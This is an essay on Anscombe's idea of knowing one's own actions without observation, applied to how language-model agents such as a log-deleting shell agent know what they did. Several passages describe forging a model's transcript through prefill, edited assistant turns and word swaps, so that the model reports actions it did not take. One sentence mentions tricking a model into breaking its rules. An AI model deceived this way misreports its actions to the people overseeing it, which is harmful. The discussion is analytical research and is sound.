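# Knowing what one is doing without observation, and language models that read back their own output

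## How a language model writes, acts and reads back what it wrote

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software around the network picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Companies use these models to build agents, programs that let the model's text trigger searches, file edits and commands on a computer. Agents can also describe their own work when asked, which raises the question of how they know what they are doing. In the philosophy of action, Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves do it. A language model receives every word it has written as new input, so it may have no way to know what it is doing except by reading its own output.

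Consider a routine job. A web shop's server is running out of disk space, and a user asks an agent to clear the old log files. The model writes a command:

`find /var/log/shop -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

The command deletes every ".log" file under that folder that has not been modified for more than thirty days. A separate program runs the command, which produces no errors or other output, and adds this result to the text that the model works from. Before the agent goes on to the two remaining folders, the user types "What are you doing?", and the model answers, "I'm deleting log files older than thirty days to free up disk space."

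A human administrator would give the same answer without looking anything up. The model may have drawn its answer from the text it has just received, since the request mentions the disk and the command mentions the thirty days. But the same network also produced the command a moment earlier, and its internal processing then might have contributed to the answer. To choose between these possibilities, one has to know what the network does at each step and how much of that remains after the step.

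### One token at a time

To turn text into numbers, a program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes as units. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. Common words tend to be one token each. *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example "I love reading system papers", which is five tokens. File paths and command options usually take more than one token each.

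The network then makes a forward pass, which is one run over the text so far. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of further layers reworks these lists one after another, and at each layer a mechanism called attention lets a position draw on the positions before it. *BUDDY* (2026), a paper on making models cheaper to run, writes this part of the pass as

$$h_n = F_L \circ F_{L-1} \circ \cdots \circ F_1 \circ F_{\text{embed}}(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

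where the $x$'s are the tokens so far, the $F$'s are the layers, and $h_n$ is the result from which a last component computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers that the layers compute along the way, at each layer and each token position, are the activations. Anyone who hopes to find a plan or an intention inside a model has to look for it there.

A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. Code outside the network then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The network receives the result only when the lengthened text becomes the input to the next pass. The procedure is the same however the probability is distributed. After `-mtime +30`, almost all of it might be on the option that deletes, while at the start of the answer to the user it might be spread over "I'm", "Deleting" and "Clearing". The process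 repeats until the draw yields a special end-of-sequence token, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes. The delete command would take about twenty rounds.

### What lasts from one step to the next

The software discards most of the activations once a pass is over. The tokens remain, and so does the key-value cache. At every layer, attention computes two lists of numbers for each position, a key and a value, which later positions use to find and take up information from that position. Storing them saves the work of processing the whole history again for every new token. *PrefillShare* (2026), which concerns the sharing of such caches between models, condenses a step of the loop into one line:

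$$(y_t, \Delta C_t) = F_\theta(y_{t-1}, C_{\text{past}})$$

The newest token $y_{t-1}$ and the existing cache $C_{\text{past}}$ go in, and the next token $y_t$ and a new slice of cache $\Delta C_t$ come out. (The notation folds the random draw into $F_\theta$.)

The cache depends only on the model and the tokens. If the same network runs over the same text again, it rebuilds the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences, no matter who wrote the text. The cache therefore holds no sign of who wrote the text that a fresh run would lack, and in this respect it is not a private memory of having written the words. Codex, the agent that Bolin describes, relies on the cache being rebuildable. Each of its requests to OpenAI's servers carries the entire conversation, and when the servers have no cached computation for it, they redo the work, which takes more time and money.

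The cache can, however, hold information that a human reader would not find in the words. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports evidence that one open model, given a request such as "Think of a food", selects a topic before it writes anything, and that the cached entries at the user's words encode this choice. The request names no food. If the finding holds up, a later forward pass that reads the cache has access to more than the visible text, even though the text and the network together determine everything in the cache.

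Text can drop out of what a model reads back during a conversation, and a user scrolling back may not notice. The context window is all the text the model can take in at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares it to a "working memory" and gives its size as one million tokens for the recent models. The transcript is the sequence of tokens now in that window, whoever wrote them. Many models write out some reasoning before they act. The log-file agent, for example, might have written that the shop's logs took up most of the disk. Older Claude models lose such reasoning when the user's next message arrives, because Anthropic's servers strip it from the history, whereas most recent ones keep it by default. On an older model, then, the agent would have to answer "What are you doing?" from the request and the command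 alone.

A model loses more of the earlier conversation on long jobs. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a method in which the model writes a summary once the conversation passes a set length, and the servers drop all the earlier messages. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the servers edit the history before it reaches Claude, while the developer's program keeps the full version. A user may therefore see a command's complete output when the model answering their question can't see any of it.

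### Acting by writing

A tool call is ordinary output that other software executes. The developer supplies descriptions of the available tools, and the model writes structured text that names one and fills in its arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. In Codex, for example, a request to run a shell command names the shell tool and gives the command and the folder to run it in. The harness, the program around the model, carries out the request, appends the output under a matching call number and queries the model again with the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

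So the same loop produces the delete command and the sentence about deleting log files. The command deletes files only because the software that receives it carries it out; the same line in a tutorial would delete nothing. In the basic arrangement, the model's response ends with the tool request, and no forward pass for that conversation takes place until the result returns, so the network computes nothing about the files while they are being deleted. The present tense in "What are you doing?" therefore fits the whole job, which still has two folders to go, better than it fits any process in the network.

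This makes it less clear what "you" refers to. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) distinguished the model itself, which is only an architecture and its trained parameters, from the systems people build around it. Shanahan argued that the bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. That conclusion is open to dispute, and it predates agents that get results back from a world they have changed, but the distinction is still useful. The knowledge behind the log-file answer might belong to the parameters, to the network while it runs, or to the whole arrangement of model, harness and transcript.

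### Who can write in the transcript

If the model does learn what it did from the transcript, it matters who else can write there.

| Writer | Contribution in the log-file case | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, and later the question | User |
| Developer | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, file permissions | System or developer |
| Tool | The outcome of the delete command | Tool output, or part of a user message |
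| Model | Its reasoning, the command, the answer | Assistant |
| Someone who prefills | Words placed in the model's turn | Assistant |

The labels don't reliably show who wrote a message. Codex inserts a message that gives the current folder and the type of shell, and labels it as the user's although no user typed it. Anthropic's interface puts the output of a developer's tools inside a user message. Messages labeled as the assistant's may also contain text the model didn't write. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude."

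A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn as if the model had written it. Anthropic reserves the term for an unfinished last message that Claude then continues. Its example follows a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant with the opening "The answer is (", and the model supplies the letter C. The broader sense takes in forged earlier turns as well. (Engineers who study the speed of these systems use "prefill" for something unrelated, the first processing of a prompt.)

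How easily an outsider can do any of this depends on the model. Claude models up to version 4.5 accept a prefilled last message, and later ones return an error. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check on some of the newest models. If a developer sends back the model's earlier reasoning but has altered the text before it, the request fails unless the developer agrees to have the reasoning removed. Anthropic introduced the check to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. The check also makes one kind of forgery harder, although it was not meant to protect a model's knowledge of its own acts.

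No such barrier exists for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and control every token they read back. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 models by replacing the word "the" with an unrelated word each time a model produced it, before the model read it back. The replies almost never stated that someone had swapped a word.

The same trick would work on the log-file agent. Suppose that after the deletion, someone edits the transcript so that the command in the model's turn copies the logs to a backup drive, and changes the user's request to match. If the transcript were the model's only source of knowledge about what it had done, it would report that it is backing up the logs. It might reject the altered record if it had another source, but that information would have to be stored somewhere other than the tokens, and a cache rebuilt from the altered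 text would contain only the backup.

### The token, the command and the effect

"What are you doing?" can be a question about several things, and the loop gives the model a different relation to each of them.

The smallest unit a language model writes is a token. The network computes how likely each possible token is before one is drawn, and it receives the drawn token as input only afterwards.

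The command spans several tokens, so no single forward pass writes all of it. Knowing the command means knowing what the whole string does, which here is to delete old logs, and that can be settled before the wording is. For example, the probabilities for the first word of a reply might be split evenly between "Deleting" and "Clearing" even though every likely continuation describes the same act. So uncertainty about the next token does not by itself imply uncertainty about the command. It would if different draws led to different commands, such as one that deletes the files and another that only lists them.

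The absence of an error is decent evidence that the files are gone from the folder, but weaker evidence that the disk has more free space. Unix systems keep a deleted file's data for as long as a running program has the file open, so if the shop's software still has one of the old logs open, deleting it removes its name but doesn't free the space. The agent would then be right to say "I'm deleting old log files" but wrong, or at least premature, to say "I'm freeing up disk space." The agent can check the free space much as a human administrator would, by running another command and reading the output.

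There are four competing views on where the knowledge in the model's answer comes from. The first is that the model learns what it did by reading the transcript, as any other reader would. The second is that practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, is in the forward pass that produces the command. The third is that the context window is part of the agent, so a model consulting its own earlier words is not observing anything outside itself. The fourth, more sceptical view is that people do no better, because people also often infer what they did from the evidence and get it wrong.

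## What Anscombe meant by knowing one's actions without observation

Anscombe's claim about knowledge came out of her attempt, in *Intention* (1957), to say what makes an action intentional. In §5 she proposed that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "Why?" applies to it, the kind that asks for the person's reasons. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this question from two other kinds of "Why?" If someone reports that the cafeteria is serving french fries and a friend asks why, the answer may give evidence, such as a sign announcing it. If the lights go out, the answer gives a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture and goes back to his office, the answer gives his reason, such as needing more coffee.

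A person can reject this last kind of question by replying, "I didn't know I was doing that." If someone flips a light switch and alerts a burglar, without knowing that anyone is in the house, she flips the switch intentionally but does not intentionally alert the burglar, even though her hand makes only one movement. In §6 Anscombe made the general point that an agent may know an action under one description and not under another.

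Knowing that one is doing something isn't enough to make it intentional, however. *Perception and Practical Knowledge* (Schwenkler, 2011) takes up Anscombe's example of a pedestrian who notices that she is operating the traffic lights as she crosses the road. If she says she knew this only because she observed it, she rejects the question "Why?" just as she would by saying she hadn't known. Intentional action therefore seems to need knowledge that does not come from noticing what one is doing.

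### Knowing where one's legs are

In §8, Anscombe began explaining such knowledge with the example of posture. People can usually tell whether their knees are bent without looking, and she held that nothing shows them this. She contrasted this with an imaginary case in which a person tells that her leg is bent by a tingle in her knee. For Anscombe, a person observes something when she has "separately describable sensations" that serve as her criterion for saying it. The person with the tingle could describe it without mentioning the bend, and would rely on it in saying that her leg was bent, but most people have no such sensation to rely on.

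For Anscombe, a person can know the position of her body without observation even when she has sensations in it. Longworth (2019) points out in *Sharing Non-Observational Knowledge* that Anscombe allowed in §28 that someone may know that her leg is bent because she has sensations. Anscombe denied that the person knows it by identifying those sensations. An injection that numbed the leg might therefore take this knowledge away without showing that the person had inferred it.

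Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, Anscombe's mentor. Wittgenstein let his index finger swing gently, felt almost nothing in it, and could still describe the movement exactly. People can also say where they feel pain, but Anscombe declined to call this knowledge, because she spoke of knowledge only where a person could think she knows and be wrong. Posture meets this condition, because a person may sincerely say that her legs are crossed, and someone who looks at them can correct her.

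People can know more than their own actions without observation. For example, they can know in this way that they jerked while falling asleep, which nobody does intentionally. Longworth classes knowledge of the position of one's limbs as receptive, because the leg's position brings about the knowledge, whereas Anscombe took an agent's knowledge of her own action to be, in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands." The example of the bent knee therefore explains "without observation" but not what makes an agent's knowledge practical.

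### Painting a wall, opening a window

Most actions affect things beyond the agent's body, and in §28 Anscombe raised this as an objection to her own account. She asked whether it is reasonable to say that someone intentionally painting a wall yellow knows this without observation, when the painter can see the color going on.

Anscombe's first reply concerns what a person must know before she can intend such a thing. The painter has learned by looking that the tin holds yellow paint, and she knows from experience what a roller does. With this knowledge she can intend to turn the wall yellow by rolling. Anscombe claimed that if the painter's opinion about the paint is correct, she knows without observation that she is turning the wall yellow. Longworth compares this with a remark in Plato's *Phaedo* that a man could not carry out his decisions without bones and sinews, but that they do not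 cause what he does. On this reading, observation makes the painter's knowledge possible but is not its basis.

Schwenkler observes that a painter who means to paint a wall yellow, but accidentally uses white paint from a mislabeled tin, is only trying to paint it yellow. Whether she knows what she is doing therefore depends on what is happening to the wall. It is natural to suggest that she knows her intention without observation but learns by observation what is taking place. Keith Donnellan, an early critic, defended a view of this sort in 1963, and commentators now call it the two-factor account.

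In §29 Anscombe refused to divide the knowledge in this way. She asked what opening a window could be except making certain movements with a certain result. If it is only that, then knowing that one is opening the window is knowing that this is taking place. Without the result, the agent would know about something less than an action. Anscombe also objected that the division makes what goes on in the agent's mind the essential part of acting, so that it is "just a grace of fate" when the window opens too. Her slogan in reply was "I do what happens." When a person opens a window, there is one event, which is both what she does and what happens.

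The slogan alone does not refute Donnellan, who could accept that there is only one event and still hold that the agent needs two sources to know about it. But the inner part of the knowledge is hard to specify, as an example from the following pages of *Intention* shows. A physiologist builds a device with a moving part that stays level as long as someone works a handle at the right speed. With a little practice, a person learns to keep it level, and she can describe what the device is doing much more exactly than what her arm is doing. So it can't be true in general that people know their bodily movements directly and work out the effects from there. A two-factor theorist has to limit the inner part to knowledge of the intention.

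The window-opener also doesn't have to find out who is opening the window. Anscombe remarked that she does not ask herself what "this body" is bringing about. In *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*, Li (2026) describes a contrasting case, in which a man discovers by observation that he has been ringing a bell. He reasons that someone is ringing the bell, that he is that person, and hence that he is ringing it. An agent's knowledge of her intentional action doesn't include the middle step of identifying herself as the person acting. *What am I and What am I doing?* argues further that nobody can understand "I do what happens" without Anscombe's other thesis, that the word "I" does not refer to anything. One can accept that the middle step is missing without accepting that thesis.

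### The shopper and the detective

If an agent's knowledge extends to what happens, it can turn out false. In §32, Anscombe used two lists to show that this kind of mistake differs from an observer's. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the basket contains margarine. The detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, but the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit," as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its summary of the example.

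Anscombe applied the same thought to people who say what they are doing. Someone says to himself, "Now I press Button A," and presses Button B. What he said is false, but people would tell him that he had pressed the wrong button, not that he had misdescribed his action. Anscombe borrowed a remark from Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, to describe such cases as mistakes of performance and not of judgment. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) gives another example, in which a woman says that she will visit a friend, gets lost and never arrives. Her listeners tell her that she should have printed a map; they don't accuse her of lying or of making a bad forecast.

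A mistake about posture is different. If someone says that her legs are crossed and they aren't, her statement needs correcting, even though she didn't base it on observation. The example of the lists therefore shows something that the example of the tingle in the knee could not.

But a shopping list is closer to a plan or an order than to knowledge. A person who writes "butter" on a list doesn't yet know anything about the basket, and the direction of fit would be the same if he lost the list on the way to the shop. Anscombe had already compared statements of intentional action with orders in §31 and found the comparison inadequate. She blamed the difficulty on modern philosophy's "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge," the assumption that facts always come first and knowledge must match them. She spent twelve sections on practical reasoning, which starts from something a person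 wants and ends in action, before she returned to the problem.

### Writing with one's eyes shut

Anscombe returned to practical knowledge in §45 with a deliberately extreme case. A man directs the construction of a building that he can't see, purely by giving orders, and gets no reports from the site. He has to settle every question in the right order, so he must use his imagination where an ordinary builder would use his eyes. Anscombe called his knowledge of what is done practical knowledge. An objector replies that he can say only what the house is like *if* the workers have obeyed him.

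Anscombe answered with an example in which she wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She asked whether, when she said what she was writing, she should have added "if my intention is getting executed" or could simply say it. Özaltun, whose article is a close reading of this one section of Anscombe's text, takes her point to be that the plain statement is not short for the conditional one. If it were, the writer's relation to her own sentence would be like that of a person who imagines something that happens to be true. The builder's orders, by contrast, are the reason the house is as it is.

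Anscombe explained what open eyes add in an earlier passage on writing, which Teichman places in §29. With his eyes open, a man can write more neatly, keep away from the edge of the paper and make sure that the words are legible. But he does the essential thing, writing such-and-such, without them, so she called observation "merely an aid." He can check the marks by looking, but he doesn't need to look to know which sentence he is writing.

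Anscombe acknowledged a weak spot in the example, which is that chalk can fail to leave a mark and a person writing with her eyes shut might not notice. §45 contains the sentence "And my knowledge would have been the same even if this had happened," and readers disagree about who is speaking. Özaltun assigns it to an imagined opponent, whom Anscombe then mocks by remarking that it would be a funny sort of knowledge whose object was not the case. On that reading, the writer whose chalk fails knows nothing about what is on the board, because nothing is there. She lacks the knowledge because she failed to write, even though she made no error of judgment. Teichman attributes the sentence to Anscombe herself. In his view, the writer can say with authority what she was writing whether or not the chalk marks the board, and if it doesn't, only the execution is at fault.

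The evidence for Özaltun's reading is mostly tone and punctuation, but the reading keeps the ordinary meaning of "know," on which nobody knows what is false. The two readings also differ less in practice than they seem to. Teichman treats "I knew, but now I stand corrected" as equivalent to "I thought I knew," and so concedes that the writer with the bad chalk lacked something.

An action can still be under way even if it is never finished. In an example Schwenkler quotes from Kevin Falvey, someone is putting the kettle on for tea when the phone rings, and she gives up. She can still say that she was making tea when her friend called. If the stove turns out to be broken, she can say only that she was trying to make tea, or was going to. An agent can therefore know that she is doing something she never finishes, but only if she could have finished it.

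Anscombe also described a case in which saying something is enough to make it true. If a visitor admires something she owns and she says, "It's yours!", the visitor owns it. She added that this works only because property is conventional. To write with chalk, paint a wall or open a window, the agent has to do more than speak, and she can do it badly.

### What "without observation" rules out

Anscombe's readers agree that painters look at the wall while they paint it, but disagree about whether looking can contribute to the painters' knowledge of what they are doing. Some conclude that the phrase "without observation" applies to less than she thought.

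Hanna Pickard (2004) proposes an account close to the example of the bent knee. On her account, people know what they are doing because they sense the position and movement of their bodies from the inside. This bodily awareness is non-observational in a fairly clear sense, since nobody else has access to it and it involves no inference, but it is still a form of perception. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, raises two objections. Signals from the muscles take some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, which is too late for someone who knows what she is doing as she starts, such as a teacher who has planned what to write on the board. People also often know their actions only under broad descriptions, such as raising an arm, without knowing which muscles are contracting.

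The objection about broad descriptions is stronger than the one about delay. The teacher could at most learn through body sense how her hand is moving, but she also knows which sentence she is writing. A delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters to someone who takes a minute to write a sentence, and Newstead allows that exact knowledge of timing might come only afterwards.

Christopher Peacocke's 2003 account also treats action as caused by an inner state, but it doesn't rely on bodily feedback. Peacocke argues by analogy with perception. What someone sees normally depends on what is in front of her, so she is entitled to take it at face value unless she has a reason for doubt. Similarly, trying to raise an arm normally leads to raising it, so someone who tries is entitled to believe that her arm is going up. Newstead thinks this is partly right, since Anscombe wrote in §48 that it is necessarily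 rare for people to be wrong about what they are doing, at least under the more immediate descriptions. But Peacocke treats the link as a reliable connection between two separate things, an inner state and a movement. For Anscombe, on Newstead's reading, the link is part of what makes the state an intention. If someone's arm hardly ever went up when she supposedly intended to raise it, nobody would have grounds for calling her state an intention.

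Newstead's alternative builds on Richard Moran's 2004 paper and on the role of purposes in Anscombe's theory. On this view, an agent's knowledge settles which action is taking place, because it supplies the description under which the event is intentional. Moran illustrated the idea with David Velleman's example of a man who is walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly realizes that he doesn't know what he is doing. The man can see the traffic, the street signs and the direction he is facing, but he can't tell from them where he was going. Moran concluded that further observation could not give the man what he had lost.

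Schwenkler raises two objections to this. First, the example would show that the man's earlier knowledge went beyond perception only if he perceived the same things before and after he forgot his purpose. Moran himself suggested otherwise when he described the street as having lost the goals and obstacles it contained when the man knew where he was going. Second, if the agent knows only the description without observation, and learns by observation that something of that description is happening, this is a subtler form of the two-factor account. Özaltun makes a similar complaint. The example shows that looking harder won't restore a forgotten purpose, but it leaves open whether perception played a part in the man's knowledge before he forgot.

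#### Inferring the action from the intention

Sarah Paul drew the opposite lesson in 2009, in *How We Know What We're Doing*. As Schwenkler sets out Paul's argument, a person knows what she intends to be doing, that she usually does what she intends, that she has the ability, and that nothing in her circumstances seems to stand in the way. From this she infers, often unconsciously, that she is doing it. Some of her knowledge of the circumstances may come from observation, but she doesn't have to observe the action itself.

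Schwenkler objects that a friend who knew the person's intention, habits and circumstances would be just as entitled to make the same inference. The agent's special position would then cover only her intention, not her action. Paul might accept that result, and whether it is a defect depends on whether one already agrees with Anscombe. A second objection is harder to answer. Someone steering a boat through a narrow passage in a storm has good reason to doubt that she will stay on course, so she can't infer from her intention that she is on it. She has to see where the boat is going, yet she is steering it through the passage intentionally.

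The same difficulty affects Kieran Setiya's account, which relies on skill. According to Setiya, someone who knows how to do something, and knows she has this ability, is justified in moving from deciding to do it to believing that she is doing it. Schwenkler replies with the example of a painter who wants a perfectly uniform yellow. She may be fully able to produce it and still need to look at the wall to know she is succeeding this time.

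On Paul's account, the man who presses Button B in the two-button case has drawn a false conclusion from his intention and his usual success. He has made a mistake in the deed, but he also holds a false belief based on evidence, which puts him partly in the detective's position. Paul's view is therefore more a rival to Anscombe's than an interpretation of it. It has the advantage of needing no special kind of knowledge.

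#### Perception as part of the agent's control

Schwenkler keeps the special kind of knowledge but drops the assumption that it must be independent of the senses. In an example he takes from Brian O'Shaughnessy, a conductor has to listen to the orchestra all the time to keep conducting, but unlike the audience, he listens in order to bring out the next bars as he wants them. If he hears the strings go wrong, he corrects them. Schwenkler argues that an agent's knowledge is non-observational because of this role in guiding the action, not because of where the knowledge comes from. The account also covers the helmsman in the storm and the person keeping the physiologist's device level.

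A pedestrian crossing the road may also trigger the traffic lights. If she finds that she is drifting into the traffic instead of crossing the road, she changes direction. If she finds that the lights aren't responding to her, she does nothing, because she wasn't trying to change them. She may use her eyes in both cases, but only her knowledge that she is crossing the road helps to keep the action going.

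Anscombe may not have held this view. Schwenkler himself quotes her statement that insofar as someone is observing or inferring that a thing is taking place, her knowledge of it is not the knowledge people have of their intentional actions. He can accept that statement only by taking "observing" to mean watching as a bystander does. This reading reasonably describes how a conductor differs from an audience, but it is narrower than the test in §8, which was whether a sensation served as one's criterion for saying something. The helmsman who says "I'm still in the channel" seems to have such a criterion.

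Schwenkler also uses his emphasis on control to answer Donald Davidson, whose criticism in the 1970s did the most to turn philosophers away from Anscombe's thesis. In Davidson's example, a clerk presses hard on a stack of paper to make ten carbon copies at once, and doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. All ten copies come out, and the clerk made them intentionally, but he didn't know, or even believe, that he was making them. Schwenkler replies that the clerk was ready to use such knowledge if he got it. If he had seen that the last sheet was blank, he would have pressed harder. If he wouldn't have cared, it would be wrong to say that he made all ten intentionally.

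Speaks reports a more modest answer from Setiya, that whenever someone acts intentionally, there is *something* she does in the belief that she is doing it. The clerk at least believes that he is pressing on the paper. Both answers keep a connection between action and knowledge but give up the claim that an agent knows her action under every description under which it is intentional. Speaks adds that Setiya's weaker principle can no longer pick out the intentional actions, because a person who flips a switch in the belief that she is doing so may also alert a burglar, and the principle doesn't determine which of the two she did intentionally. Davidson's example therefore counts against Anscombe's thesis in its original, universal form, but it doesn't affect the ordinary cases in which people do know what they are doing.

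#### An aid or a part?

Li distinguishes three roles that observation might have. It might be evidence from which the agent works out what she is doing, which Li, like Anscombe, rejects. It might enable the action, as light enables reading. Or it might be part of the knowledge itself, as Li holds. He builds on a 2024 paper by Adrian Haddock, who held that knowing one's action is a single act with two sides, in which the agent knows herself as the one acting and knows the thing she acts on through her senses. Li uses Jean-Paul Sartre's descriptions of experience to explain how perception can belong to such an act. Someone running for a tram sees it as a tram she has to catch, without first seeing a vehicle and then deciding what to do about it. Likewise, a person about to open a window sees it as something to open.

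Li argues that writers use their eyes to guide the pen as well as to check that the words are legible. The margins limit where the pen can go, and the marks already on the page guide the next stroke. With their eyes shut, writers can still get some of this guidance from the feel of the paper, though it is cruder. Li asks whether anyone could still write with every sense cut off.

The examples establish that perception guides writing. Anscombe could have agreed, since she said that the eyes help a man to write neatly and keep off the edge of the paper. To conclude that perception is also part of the *knowledge* of what one is writing, Li needs Haddock's two-sided picture, and largely takes it as a premise. Someone who thinks perception only enables this knowledge can reply that perception guides the writing without being part of knowing what one writes. This reply is harder to give for anyone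 who agrees with Özaltun that the agent knows by doing, because if doing is itself a way of knowing, it is difficult to hold that perception is part of the doing but not of the knowing.

Longworth describes a neighboring debate that suggests caution in drawing this line. Tyler Burge pointed out that someone working through a long proof relies on memory to keep hold of the earlier lines, though her memory is not one of the premises. He then claimed that hearing plays the same background role when people understand speech, but later withdrew that claim. Longworth finds it plausible that hearing is part of that understanding. Showing that a sense is necessary doesn't establish whether it is an aid to understanding or part of it, and neither does showing that nobody infers anything from it.

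### Four tests for practical knowledge

The disputes leave four marks of practical knowledge that one can check separately.

| Test | Question | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Can the agent say what she is doing without relying on evidence that she is doing it? | Saying "I'm opening the window" while opening it | Noticing that one is operating the traffic lights |
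| Error | If what she says and what she does come apart, is the mistake in the doing? | Pressing Button B after saying "Now I press Button A" | The detective's record of the wrong purchase |
| Fact | Does she know what actually happens, and not only what she intends? | Writing a sentence that appears on the board | Writing with chalk that leaves no mark |
| Description | Does she know the action under the description in question? | Flipping the switch | Alerting the burglar |

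The dispute over perception affects only the evidence test. In its strict form, the agent may not base what she says she is doing on anything she perceives. In the looser form that Schwenkler's account suggests, she may perceive the action as long as she uses what she perceives to guide it and doesn't merely find out about it as a bystander would. The helmsman in the storm passes only the looser form. On Paul's account, people fail both forms because they infer what they are doing from what they know of their intentions.

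No single test is sufficient. Knowing that one's knee is bent passes the evidence test but not the error test, because a person who is wrong about her knee has to correct what she said. The man at the buttons passes the error test but fails the fact test, because he isn't pressing Button A. The results can also change with how the action is described. The clerk with the carbon paper knows that he is pressing on the stack, but not that he is making ten copies.

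## The view that a model learns what it did by reading it

The simplest explanation of the log-file answer is that the model found the delete command in the transcript and described it. Anyone else with the same transcript could have done so too. The way the loop works supplies an argument for this view:

1. Code outside the network chooses each token. The forward pass before the choice yields only probabilities.
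2. The chosen token reaches the network as input to the next pass, through the same channel as a user's words.
3. Within that input, only a role marker identifies the token as the model's own, and other people can write under that marker.
4. A model therefore learns what it wrote as any reader would. It stands to its output as the detective stands to the shopper's basket.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nothing in the network except the text connects the writing of the command to the later answer.

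Code outside the network makes the final choice of each token, though the network may have made one token far more likely than the rest. There is a separate dispute about how a random draw affects the model's knowledge when the odds are more even. The reading view depends only on the fact that the network must receive each token before it can continue.

### One channel for the model and the user

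*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the input of a chat system as a single growing text in which the user's words alternate with the model's. Cues such as "BOT:" show whose turn it is, and the software removes them before the user sees the text. The embedding layer turns the token "delete" into the same list of numbers whether the user or the model wrote it.

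*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to illustrate an error that a shared channel can lead a model to make. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, but the records don't include what the expert knew. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there.

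Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it computes

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{box 1 opened}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

and becomes certain of finding the prize, although it chose blindly. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, something that the model brought about without knowing where the prize was:

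$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{box 1 opened})) = P(\text{prize in 1}) = \tfrac12$$

Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that retells the example, attributes the error to confusing data the model generated with data from a third person.

The log-file agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the user hadn't said where the logs were, and the model guessed `/var/log/shop`. An administrator typing that path would be good evidence that the folder exists, because administrators usually know their own servers. The model's guess is no evidence, but a model that reads its own command as it would read an administrator's will conclude that the folder exists. Similarly, the detective can reasonably infer from the butter in the basket that the household has run out, but not if the shopper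 picked it up at random.

A shared channel doesn't make this error inevitable. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training can teach a network to treat its own actions as interventions. They also note that the error matters less when the rest of the input settles the question, as it would if the user had named the folder. But to treat its own tokens differently, a network needs some way to tell which tokens are its own.

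### What marks a token as the model's own

The role marker is an obvious cue for a model to use in recognizing its own text, but it may not be the only one. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that one open model's implicit recognition of its own text depended on the assistant marker after an early stage of assistant training, but not after the next stage. The third premise is therefore too strong for at least some models.

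Defenders of the reading view can weaken it without giving up much. A teacher may recognize a pupil's unsigned essay by its style, and a person may recognize her own old letter in the same way. Both rely on evidence in the text. The view would face a serious problem only if a model could know what it had written without relying on the text.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a condition of this sort for introspection, called "internality." A model's description of its internal state doesn't count as introspective if the model could have inferred it from its earlier output. For example, a model might notice from its own strange replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules. It has learned something true about itself, but a bystander could have learned it in the same way. The reading view says that every report a model gives of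 what it did is inferred from its output in this way. Lindsey reports that some Claude models can sometimes use earlier activations to say that words inserted in their turn were not their own, but calls introspection in current models highly unreliable.

The possibility of forgery also doesn't show that a model normally has to read the transcript to know what it did. A forged signature might convince someone that she wrote a letter ten years ago, but this wouldn't show that she normally has to look for her signature to know what she is writing. Similarly, a forged command might deceive a model even if it has other ways of knowing what it did when the transcript is genuine.

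Anscombe's pedestrian is a closer comparison than the detective, who didn't put anything in the basket. The pedestrian changes the traffic lights but still learns of it by observation. Someone who holds the reading view can therefore accept that the model produced the command but deny that producing it gave the model any special knowledge of it.

### Does a model observe its tokens?

Anscombe's test in §8 is whether a person has a separately describable sensation that serves as her criterion for what she says. Someone reading a smudged page can meet this test. She might describe a mark as a tall stroke with a loop beside it and conclude that it is probably a "b". A language model has nothing that corresponds to the stroke and the loop. The tokenizer has already identified each token, and the network receives a number that stands only for that token, so the model has no appearance from which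 to conclude that the token is "delete".

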